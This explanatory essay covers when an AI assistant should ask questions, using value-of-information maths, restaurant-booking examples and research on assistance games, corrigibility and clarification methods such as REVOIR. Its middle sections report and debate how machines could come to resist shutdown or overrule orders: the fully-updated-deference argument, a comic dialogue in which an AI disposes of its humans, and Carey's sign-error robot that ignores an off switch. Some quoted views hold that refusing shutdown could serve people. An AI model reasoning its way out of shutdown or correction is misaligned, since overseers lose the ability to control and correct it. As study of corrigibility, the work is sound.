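A machine can reach zero expected gain without having found the truth. An assistant that books the same Italian restaurant for a woman every Friday, and always gets a polite thank-you, learns nothing about whether she would prefer the Thai place next door. Its beliefs have stopped changing because its plan produces no evidence that could change them.

### When answers are sometimes wrong

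Expected information gain is necessary for a question to have value, but not sufficient. The booking example shows why. The assistant is choosing between two restaurants, and the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Suppose the person reads the assistant's message in a hurry and names the restaurant she wants only 90% of the time.

| How sure the assistant is | Replies that are right | Book now | Ask, then book | Value of the question | Expected information gain |
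|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.88 bits |
| 70% | 90% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.46 bits |
| 95% | 100% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.29 bits |
| 95% | 90% | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.12 bits |

When the assistant is 70% sure, it does best to follow her reply, whatever she says. It then makes the right booking 90% of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure which restaurant she wants, and she names the other one. Either she wants the other one and answered correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or she wants the first one and slipped, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The slip is about twice as likely, so the assistant is still 68% sure of its original choice and books it anyway. Her answer would change how sure the assistant is but not what it books, so asking has no value, even if every payoff is ten or a thousand times larger.

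For two possible wants and two equally bad mistakes, the general rule is

value of a question = max(0, q − p) × (value of a right booking − value of a wrong one)

where q is how often replies are right and p is how sure the assistant already is. As the assistant learns, p rises, and once it passes q the assistant has no reason to ask a single question of this kind.

Ninety per cent is a fairly realistic figure for q. In the interview study of 1,052 Americans, people gave the same survey answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, and people had settled views but sometimes answered against them at random, each answer would have matched the person's view just over 88% of the time.

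A question can regain its value if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the likelier restaurant cooks everything with nuts, and the woman would want the other one only if a guest is allergic. Booking the likelier restaurant by mistake then loses 100 instead of 10. For an assistant that is 95% sure, the expected value is 4.5 if it books at once and about 7.6 if it asks, because it now switches restaurants if she names the other one. Asking therefore adds about 3, even though a tenth of her answers are wrong.

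A question that is worthless alone can also become worth asking if the assistant can follow it up. If it asks again whenever her reply contradicts its guess, and she slips independently each time, two contrary replies make it 81% sure that its guess was wrong. It then switches, and the plan of asking up to twice is worth 0.62. This doesn't work if she misreads both messages in the same way, for instance because the restaurants have similar names.

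Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, applies noisy answers to the off-switch game. An assistant is thinking of booking a traveller an expensive hotel. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking at once is worth 40. If it proposes the hotel and her decision always reflects what she wants, waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The benefit of deferring to her is only 0.5, so it takes few errors to remove it. If she gives the wrong reply with probability ε, deferring is worth

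40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%.

Neth distinguishes deferring to the traveller from listening to her. An assistant that defers follows her decision, while one that listens may book the hotel even if she refuses. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening is worth exactly 40, the same as not asking, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she replied.

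This result also weakens one of the attractions of the off-switch game. The game seemed to let developers avoid the very hard task of writing a reward function that captures what people want, because a suitably uncertain machine would defer anyway. But when people's answers are noisy, whether the machine defers depends on its starting probabilities, which Neth thinks are probably just as hard to get right. At any error rate above zero, a machine that starts out confident enough will act without deferring.

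Neth adds that some machines might not value information at all. The proof that a free answer never lowers expected utility assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine has reason to doubt that it will update correctly. This doubt can make it rational to refuse even free information.

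### Fully updated deference

Answers need not be noisy for a machine to stop deferring. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that studies risks from advanced AI, described a more general difficulty that they call the problem of *fully updated deference*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine in an assistance game pursues whichever of several candidate goals is the right one, and is unsure which that is.
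2. What people say and do is evidence about which goal is right.
3. The machine can therefore learn about the goal by watching and questioning people.
4. Once it has learned all it can, their orders tell it nothing new.
5. A machine that is much more capable than people will then expect to achieve the goal better by acting on its own conclusions than by letting them stop it.
6. It can foresee all this while it is still uncertain, so it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

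The standard illustration has three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and no outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine starts by pursuing U₁, and its programmers walk towards the off switch. It infers that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ equally likely. Suppose the machine would score 100 if it pursued the right function and 0 if it pursued a wrong one. People acting without it would score 60 on the right function, because they know what they want but are less capable.

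| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing U₁ | 0 |
| Picks U₂ or U₃ and pursues it | 50 |
| Splits its efforts between U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off | 60 |
| Avoids the switch, learns which function is right, then pursues it | up to 100 |

Without the last option, the machine accepts being switched off. Adding candidates strengthens its reason to accept, since a guess among a thousand functions would nearly always be wrong, while people would still score 60. With the last option, the machine prefers to stay on as long as it can learn enough to score more than 60, however many candidates there are.

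A machine can stop deferring long before it stops being uncertain. Here it has not yet determined whether U₂ or U₃ is right, but it can predict that it will find out and that, whichever is right, it will then judge staying on to have been better. If it were switched off now, it would lose up to 40 points.

Programmers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it cannot learn the goal from people's behaviour. That would also remove its reason to defer, because it would no longer treat their move towards the switch as a sign that U₁ was wrong. It would act on the average of the three functions, like the robot whose owner was on a flight.

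The score of 60 may be too low, because people who switch off a machine usually intend to repair it and start it again. The alternative is then people with the help of a better machine. If the first machine expected them to score 95, it would have much more reason to defer. But it would still compare that score with what it could achieve itself, and to defer it would have to trust its successor's idea of the goal over its own.

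Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a comic dialogue. An AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans say it should let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks what the colour is, they answer red, and it gets rid of them and makes red paperclips. Their answer removed its only reason to let them decide anything, so a machine's willingness to ask doesn't guarantee that it will accept a refusal.

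### If the machine's model of wants is right

Several researchers think the argument proves less than it seems to. Ivan Vendrov notes in a reply that none of the three functions in the standard illustration is what the humans want. The machine therefore gives the true function a probability of zero from the start, which would ruin almost any design. If the true function is on the list, he argues, a machine that refuses to be switched off may be right that shutdown would be bad for people, in which case its refusal serves them. Otherwise it has made an error of fact, and such errors should become rarer as machines become more capable.

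Shah does not find fully updated deference very compelling either. He wrote in reply to Cohen that if a machine had the right list of possible goals and read the evidence correctly, it would be fine for it to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. In his terms, the machine would be aligned but not *corrigible* (willing to accept correction). If an assistant of this kind stopped asking the woman about Friday, it would be because it had already learned what she wanted. If she liked being consulted for its own sake, an accurate model of her wants would include that.

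Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre behind much of the work on assistance games, defended them in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a machine should start with weak assumptions and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it can still learn. It could become certain of a terrible goal, he said, only if its designers had made it give every other goal a probability of zero. He also thought small errors were tolerable. If the closest goal on the machine's list gives people 99.9% of what the true goal would, they are probably still far better off than without the machine.

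Russell adds that in the off-switch game, the machine can announce any plan and wait for approval, including a plan to keep observing. If the machine isn't sure that people would allow that, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has the usual reason to ask. If observing is certain to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it. Yudkowsky answers that the machine also looks ahead to what it will do once it has finished observing.

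### If the model is wrong

Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect rule for learning what people want would produce a machine that nobody needs to stop, but he doubts that anyone can state such a rule. He points out that a machine stops asking when more information isn't worth the effort of getting it, even if the machine is still uncertain. Its best estimate at that point may be far from what people want.

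Paul Christiano takes a middle position. Some researchers doubt that anybody can write a learning procedure that ends up with the right values, so they want machines that defer to people, to keep a wrong procedure from being fatal. Christiano thinks the argument is a good one against relying on uncertainty about the goal for this protection, because the uncertainty ends once the machine has learned all it can from the evidence. He thinks one can still be optimistic if that point is a long way off. He reports that Russell hopes the scientific study of human thinking can keep pace with AI, so that the current best model of human values is always good enough to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a stopgap.

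Vendrov expects capable machines to make fewer mistakes, but greater intelligence need not change a machine's assumptions about how wants lead to behaviour. Those assumptions determine what the machine counts as evidence about a want, and so whether evidence can correct its mistakes. An assistant that takes every complaint about its bookings as a sign that the user is having a bad day can become more intelligent without learning that the user dislikes the bookings. Shah himself has similar doubts about assistance games. He thinks it is hard to build a list of possible goals that is guaranteed to include the true one, and hard to choose the right rule for turning observations into probabilities, since no fact about the world settles what that rule should be.

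The dispute is mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that people can no longer correct, and Astral Codex Ten describes it the same way. From the outside, people can't tell whether a machine has stopped asking because it has learned what they want or because it is wrongly confident that it has. Two papers from 2017 explain how a machine could become wrongly confident in this way.

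### Robots that overrule orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to estimate what she wants, then does whatever best serves that estimate. It measures *obedience*, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying.

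They prove that a robot with a correct model, which acts on the average of its beliefs about what she wants, never does worse on average than the obedient one. This robot always obeys only if she never makes mistakes. If she does, it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her anyway. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by overruling her, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable.

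Milli and colleagues then gave a simulated robot a wrong model. The robot chose between 10 actions, each described by 10 features, and the human's wants were a set of weights on those features. When the robot's model left out some features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient than it would have been with the true model, and it still did better than the robot that simply obeyed.

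A restaurant choice shows why missing features do so much harm. Suppose an assistant's model of the woman contains only price and distance. One restaurant is cheap and near, another is expensive and far, and a third is exactly halfway between them in both price and distance. The middle restaurant is never the single best choice, whatever weights the assistant gives to the two features. She orders it because it is quiet. The assistant can't represent quietness, so it treats her order as a mistake and books one of the others. More orders like this won't help, because no weights on price and distance can explain them.

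Milli and colleagues propose a test that can catch this. The robot starts by obeying every order, for the first ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence. A robot that picks the wants that best explain her orders, without weighing them against starting probabilities, should almost always have followed the order. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. With this test, the robot earned more than before when features were missing and did just as well when they weren't. The researchers recommend that robots eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

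A robot that uses this simplified way of estimating wants also has the advantage of acting the same even if it misjudges how often the human makes mistakes. The theoretically best robot is optimal only if its assumptions are right, so the same misjudgment changes how it acts.

### A sign error

The second paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), is about errors that more learning doesn't fix. Carey imagines a robot that must choose between a cautious action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on what the human wants, represented by θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign where a minus sign should be.

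| θ | Cautious action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, as a faulty robot calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 − 52 × 0 = 2 | 2 + 52 × 0 = 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 52 × 1 = −50 | 2 + 52 × 1 = 54 |

A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better whatever θ is, so no order from the human changes its choice. It could ask her about θ, get a truthful answer, interpret it correctly, and still do the opposite of what she needs. Asking has no value for this robot, as in the booking example with the 95%-sure assistant, because no reply would change what it does.

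A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the human then loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot calculates an expected value of 54 for carrying on and 0 for stopping.

The earlier proofs do not rule this out, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the value of its actions are correct. Carey thinks such errors are quite likely in practice, since developers will have to approximate the calculations with many rules of thumb, and an off switch is meant for use when something has gone wrong.

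Carey also shows how a faulty robot could pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose an assistant's software records both decaffeinated and ordinary coffee as "coffee", and the woman it serves always orders decaf. During the initial period, the assistant correctly predicts "coffee" every time, so it concludes that its model of her is excellent. Then it starts ordering for her and always brings ordinary coffee. If it instead confused carrying on with shutting down, it could indefinitely ignore an order to shut down.

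Carey prefers to take the decision away from the robot. If programmers make it shut down on command whatever it calculates, the human can order the cautious action and use the switch if the robot disobeys. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. This remedy fails if the robot can achieve its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down would make even a working one switch itself off. If the reward only makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down, it will avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a tiny benefit. Carey concludes that developers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to check rigorously, that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

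*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach and gives the machine a small set of separate utilities. It includes a formal test of whether the off switch still works, that is, whether the machine ends up off if it waits and the human answers "off". The paper proves that these utilities are enough to make a machine corrigible in a one-round off-switch game in which the players may not see the whole situation. This kind of deference doesn't have to come from uncertainty about what people want, so it need not fade as the machine learns. But a machine that stops when ordered to may still never ask, so the person has to notice that something is wrong.

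### How intelligence changes the value of a question

In the simple booking case, the value of a question depends on how sure the assistant is, how reliable the answers are and how much is at stake. Greater intelligence affects all three, in different directions.

Greater intelligence makes questions less valuable mainly by making the assistant surer of what people want. A more intelligent assistant can infer more from the evidence it has, and it can observe more. It may also find plans that avoid the need to choose, such as a quiet corner table that suits both an ordinary dinner and an important one, or a booking with free cancellation. If its judgement improves while people answer as carelessly as before, it will more often be right to trust its own guess over a single hasty reply.

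But a more intelligent assistant may also get better answers from people. It can word a question so that nobody misreads it, or notice that a reply doesn't fit and check. If the assistant is 95% sure and these steps raise the share of correct replies from 90% to 99%, the value of asking rises from 0 to 0.8. At stakes of plus or minus 100, it rises to 8.

A more capable assistant also takes on more important tasks. A mistake in booking a table can waste an evening, but a mistake in managing a family's savings or negotiating the sale of their house can do lasting damage. As the wedding venue example showed, higher stakes can make asking worthwhile even when the assistant has less doubt about what someone wants. A more capable assistant can also use answers that a weaker one couldn't. Asking someone which of two languages she would like a contract in is useful only if the assistant can write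 in both.

A more capable machine can do new things, and often there is no record of whether anyone wants them. Russell has imagined a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange, and people's purchase histories don't show what they would think of that. Better reasoning can also raise doubts that a weaker reasoner never had. The assistant that connected the woman's searches for rents abroad with Friday's dinner became less sure that Friday was an ordinary evening. The argument that expected information gain must shrink to zero applies only if people's wants are fixed. When people change their minds, there is something new to learn, so an assistant that allows for this never becomes fully updated.

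These effects add up differently for different wants. For wants that nearly everyone shares, doubt falls almost to zero, so asking isn't worthwhile even when the stakes are very high. A competent rescuer doesn't need to ask whether someone wants their mother rescued from a burning building. For facts that only the person knows, doubt can't fall below the information limit, so questions become more valuable wherever greater intelligence gives the machine more power to act. If the best possible guess is still wrong 30% of the time, a reliable answer that is worth 6 when the machine is choosing a dinner is worth 600 when it is deciding something a hundred times as important.

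The assistant, however, decides whether to ask based on its own estimate of how sure it should be. Suppose it is 95% sure of its restaurant guesses, but only 60% of them are right, while 90% of the woman's replies would be right. It calculates that asking is worth nothing. If it knew its real success rate, it would follow her replies and gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 on each booking. More intelligence helps if it helps the assistant learn how often it is wrong. But if the assistant's model leaves out quietness, or has the wrong sign on a preference, more intelligence may only make it surer of the wrong restaurant.

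## What questions cost and when they are worth it

Asking the woman a question that would improve Friday's booking by 6 is a bad idea if the burden of answering it is 7. A question burdens her in several ways.

Questions take up a person's time, most obviously because she has to read them and reply. If a question interrupts her work, she loses more than those seconds, because she has to find her place again afterwards. She also has to understand the question, which is hard when it concerns work she hasn't followed, such as whether to merge two supplier lists before removing the duplicates. Then she has to form an answer. She knows immediately whether she eats meat, but she may need several minutes to decide how much extra she would pay for a shorter flight. People who get too many questions also stop reading them properly, so their answers get worse.

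*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured the harm a badly timed interruption does to people, and summed up the result in their title as "more speed and stress".

People will put up with some of this inconvenience if they get something in return. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people trained a robot arm in two ways. One was to steer the arm through five demonstrations. The other was to give one demonstration and then answer 15 questions, each a choice between two movements. The robot took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several people complained about the wait. Participants found the method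 with questions no easier, but they thought it trained the robot to do the task better and said they would rather use it again.

### Careless answers

When people are asked so many questions that they answer carelessly, each question is worth less. Under the earlier rule for unreliable replies, a question is worth 4 when the assistant is 70% sure of the restaurant and 90% of replies are right. If the woman has answered so many questions that only 75% of her replies are right, the same question is worth 1, and at 70% it is worth nothing.

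Suppose she gets ten such questions a day, worth 40 in total, and an eleventh would tire her enough to lower her share of correct replies from 90% to 89%. Each of the other ten would then be worth 3.8 instead of 4, a total loss of 2. The eleventh question would have to be worth more than 2 to make up for that loss, not counting her time.

Requests for approval have the same problem, often called approval fatigue. In the earlier example, it was worth 3 to show the woman a booking before confirming it, because she would cancel it if it was wrong. If she approves everything out of habit, the check is worth nothing. It may also do harm, because the assistant may treat her approval as evidence that the booking was right.

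How quickly people reach this point matters a lot for assistants that ask often, but the experiments in this section did not measure it. Their designers either left fatigue out or chose a penalty for each question themselves.

### Ten agents and one person

Someone may soon have many assistants working at once. Suppose the woman runs a small business with ten AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Each agent asks her one question every 15 minutes, and each question takes her a minute to answer:

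10 agents × 4 questions an hour × 1 minute = 40 minutes an hour

Each agent's questions are reasonable on their own, but together they take up two-thirds of her working day. A question arrives every 90 seconds on average, which leaves her about 30 seconds at a time for her own work. If she needs 30 seconds to get back into it, she gets none of it done. With fifteen agents, answering questions would take up all of her time.

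The agents also have to wait. If their questions arrive at random and she does nothing but answer them, the standard formula for this kind of queue gives an average wait of one minute with ten agents and seven minutes with 14. Each additional agent therefore slows down all the others, and an agent that considers only whether its own question is worth a minute of her time ignores this delay.

Suppose she decides to spend no more than 20 minutes an hour on questions. She would do best to answer the 20 most valuable ones and let the agents guess the rest. One way to do this is to set a minimum value for questions and raise it until only 20 an hour qualify. Agents can also share answers. If six of them need to know which currency to use in a report, she has to tell only one. If the agents saved all their questions and presented them once an hour, she would still spend 40 minutes answering them,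 but she would have the other 20 minutes without interruption.

Faster agents make the problem worse. If the ten agents work twice as fast and still ask as many questions per task, the questions they ask each hour will take 80 minutes to answer.

### Ten bits per second

People cannot speed up much in return. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. When someone types, their choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press it does not. English text carries roughly one bit per character because so many letters are predictable, so a typist who enters ten characters a second transmits about 10 bits per second.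 Perception and memory tasks give similar rates.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Zheng and Meister estimate that a person's senses receive about a billion bits per second, 100 million times their limit for human thought and action. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. This matters little here, because answering a question takes deliberate thought. Estimates for speech also depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words.

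Settling the eight open details of the holiday in the earlier example with yes-or-no questions would take a person a few minutes, because nearly all the effort goes into reading the questions and deciding what she wants. At 10 bits per second, giving the eight answers could in theory take her less than a second. An assistant can therefore save her a lot of time by asking one open question that lets her describe the holiday in her own words.

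For bigger tasks, the obstacle is how slowly people communicate. The sisters dividing their parents' things would have to communicate 155 million bits, which at 10 bits per second would take one person almost six months without sleep.

### Waiting, asking or acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz set out 12 principles for software that acts on a guess about what its user wants. Several are about the burden of interrupting the user. Software should consider what the user is focused on and whether it could wait for a better moment. It should ask about important uncertainties, but take into account how much a needless question would bother the user. When it is unsure, it should do less and do it correctly.

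Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to arrange meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, based on what it had learned from about 1,000 sample messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz compares their expected utilities. They are equal at a threshold p*:

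p* = harm of acting when unwanted / (harm of acting when unwanted + loss from not acting when wanted)

The following utilities are invented, but they show how asking fits in.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1 | 0.6 |

If the program could not ask, it should act whenever p was above 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 40%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below about 23%, ask between 23% and 71%, and act above 71%. If the user is busy and this lowers the utility of asking by 0.15, asking is never the best choice, and the program should go back to acting above 40%. So whether the program should ask about an email depends on how busy the user is as well as on p.

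LookOut also had ways to make a wrong guess less annoying. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. If it asked a question and got no reply, it waited a while, then apologised and disappeared. It waited longer when it calculated that the user probably wanted help, or when it detected the user saying "hmmm".

### Why an easy question can beat a more informative one

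To keep questions to a minimum, an assistant might choose the ones whose answers would give it the most information. Bıyık and colleagues show that this can fail when people can't answer those questions reliably. Suppose a self-driving car has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic, and all speeds from 20 to 30 mph seem equally likely. The question "would you rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph?" splits the range exactly in half, so a perfect answer would provide one bit of information. But no human can feel the difference, so the answer will be nearly random.

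Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by a measure that allows for this:

information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | want) ]

The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, on average, when answering about their own wants. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious.

Suppose the owner's utility falls by one unit for each mph away from their favourite speed, and the owner chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The question "Would you rather merge at 22 or 30 mph?" divides the range slightly unevenly, so a perfect answerer's reply would give 0.97 bits, a little less than their reply to the question about 24.9 and 25.1 mph. With this owner, the easier 22-or-30 question gives about 0.73 bits, roughly 100 times the 0.007 bits from the other question.

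An earlier leading method picked the questions whose answers the robot could least predict, without considering how hard they were for the person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by that method's own measure, no question scores higher than one that offers the same option twice. They also compared the method with information gain in studies where 15 people answered questions about simulated robots and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. People rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

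Inferring first also makes questions more useful. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot learns at least as much by watching demonstrations before asking questions as by asking first, because it can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. In simulations, a robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. But on the robot arm task, which is hard to demonstrate well, three poor demonstrations were worse than one.

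Their robot stops asking when the information expected from the best remaining question no longer justifies the time it takes to answer. Someone must then decide how many minutes of a person's time a bit of information is worth, even though the number of bits doesn't reflect how much the answer matters. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, avoid this by measuring how much an answer would improve the robot's next actions. Their robot asks only when that improvement exceeds a set threshold.

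They tried it with 22 people, who answered questions from a simulated car on a busy motorway. When stuck behind a slower car, for example, it might ask whether to slow down or overtake. A rival method asked whenever the car was very uncertain about how good its best action was. It asked 10.3 questions on average, of which about 8.5 repeated the previous one. Their method, which considered the value of an answer, asked 8.2 questions and repeated none. The car's average speed was 8% away from what people had said they wanted, compared with 15% under the rival method. People also agreed more strongly that it asked at important moments (5.3 out of 7, against 4.0).

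### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to assistants that use ordinary language. Nobody can list every possible want or question in advance, so the paper's method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few of each.

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. There are several versions of the film, with different actors. REVOIR then works in four steps:

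1. It lists up to five things the person might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores how well each one fits the conversation and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It writes up to five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a person with each candidate want would give.
3. It updates its probabilities after each simulated reply, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores how well that answer would serve the person.
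4. It compares the best question with answering straight away, and takes whichever has the higher value. If it asks, it starts again with the real reply.

The comparison in the last step is roughly this:

value of asking = expected score after the reply − cost of the question and reply

value of acting = expected score now + P(correction) × (expected score after a correction − cost of the correction)

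If the conversation ends once the assistant has answered, nobody can correct a wrong answer, so the last part no longer applies. Suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a probability of 70% and the remake 30%. Naming only the 1947 actor has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which version the person means raises that to 1, so REVOIR asks unless the penalty for the extra question and reply is more than 0.3.

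The assistant learns nothing new about this person from the simulated replies, because of the data-processing inequality. It can only use them to work out whether a real reply would be useful.

In the film test and others like it, REVOIR penalizes messages by length. In one setting, the penalty starts after 100 words for a message from the assistant and after 50 for a reply from the user, then rises with each extra word. This accounts for the effort of reading and writing but not for the interruption, since a short question carries no penalty even if it is the fifth in a row.

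### What REVOIR achieved

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions like the one about Santa. The language model GPT-4o-mini both played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the first version of the test, the assistant's answer was final. In the second, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer and let the assistant try again.

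| How the assistant decides | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Asks until it is sure enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Maximises information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
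| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |

A model that already had the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so the realistic range of scores is narrow. REVOIR closed about a third of the gap between answering immediately and that score by asking two questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let it use more words, it asked 5.6 questions and closed almost half the gap. The version that maximised information gain asked as many as nine questions and did no better than REVOIR had with two, because it kept asking questions that reduced its uncertainty but no longer improved its answers.

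REVOIR scored only slightly higher than simple prompting here, 0.544 to 0.541, when each asked about four questions. The gap was wider with GPT-5.4-mini, which asked very few questions when it was only prompted to reason. With that model, REVOIR gave the most correct answers, and the two methods based on uncertainty came close only by asking 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The second test, ADAPT, has an assistant make breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the assistant satisfies. These figures are for users new to the assistant.

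| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or act | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, given other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well with two questions as the assistant that always asked did with 22. Data on what other users liked improved its performance further by helping it choose what to ask about.

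Weighing questions against actions does not account for all of this. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version treated each complete set of preferences as one candidate and, without examples, satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences. It used the same rule for deciding when to ask and asked about as many questions, but did no better than simple prompting. An assistant can't reliably calculate what an answer is worth if its list of possible preferences is poor.

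Since a language model played the user in both tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check some of the film-style conversations. In 72 of 89 cases, the people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the table shows.

REVOIR also did well with a simulated user who, a fifth of the time, gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." Such careless replies do less damage than a tired person confidently naming the wrong restaurant, because the assistant can see that it has learned nothing from them.

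### When a correction is cheaper than a question

When users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked about one question instead of two and relied on users to object if it was wrong. The other methods in the first table asked more questions when corrections were possible, and received corrections as well. Counting both questions and corrections, REVOIR needed slightly more help than it did without corrections in the setting shown, but less in the settings that allowed longer messages.

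The restaurant example shows when this makes sense. With the assistant 70% sure and bookings worth 10 or −10 as before, asking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8 if a question costs the woman 2. Now suppose that she can change the booking free of charge, and that doing so costs her 3 in time and irritation. If the assistant books its best guess, she has to do something only when the guess is wrong:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1

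The question isn't worth asking here, even though the assistant is quite unsure, because the expected cost of a correction is only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. In general, acting first is better when the chance of a mistake times the cost of correcting it is less than the cost of asking.

Acting first works only if she notices the mistake in time. If she doesn't notice half of the wrong bookings until Friday evening, acting first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.15 × (−10) = 6.55, and the assistant should ask. It should also ask before doing anything irreversible, such as sending an angry email or deleting the only copy of a file.

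Another way to avoid a question is to give an answer that covers several possibilities. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by naming the actors in four versions. When it answered directly in this way after a little reasoning, it scored higher on CondAmbigQA than with any method that asks questions, including REVOIR. However, the scoring did not penalise length, and a long answer shifts effort to the reader. Covering several possibilities also doesn't work when the assistant has to choose one action, such as booking a restaurant for the evening.

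### How the value of an answer changes during a task

An agent that works for an hour can also choose when to ask. An early question may be unnecessary, because the agent might have found the answer while working. If it asks late, it may already have done much of the work wrongly.

Gulati and colleagues measured this trade-off in 84 tasks from three existing tests. Each task lacked something the agent needed, such as the goal (what to produce) or the input (where to find the data). Without waiting for the agent to ask, the researchers sent it the missing information at a chosen point, for instance "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". They set that point as a percentage of the steps the agent took when it had all the information from the start. They then recorded whether the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

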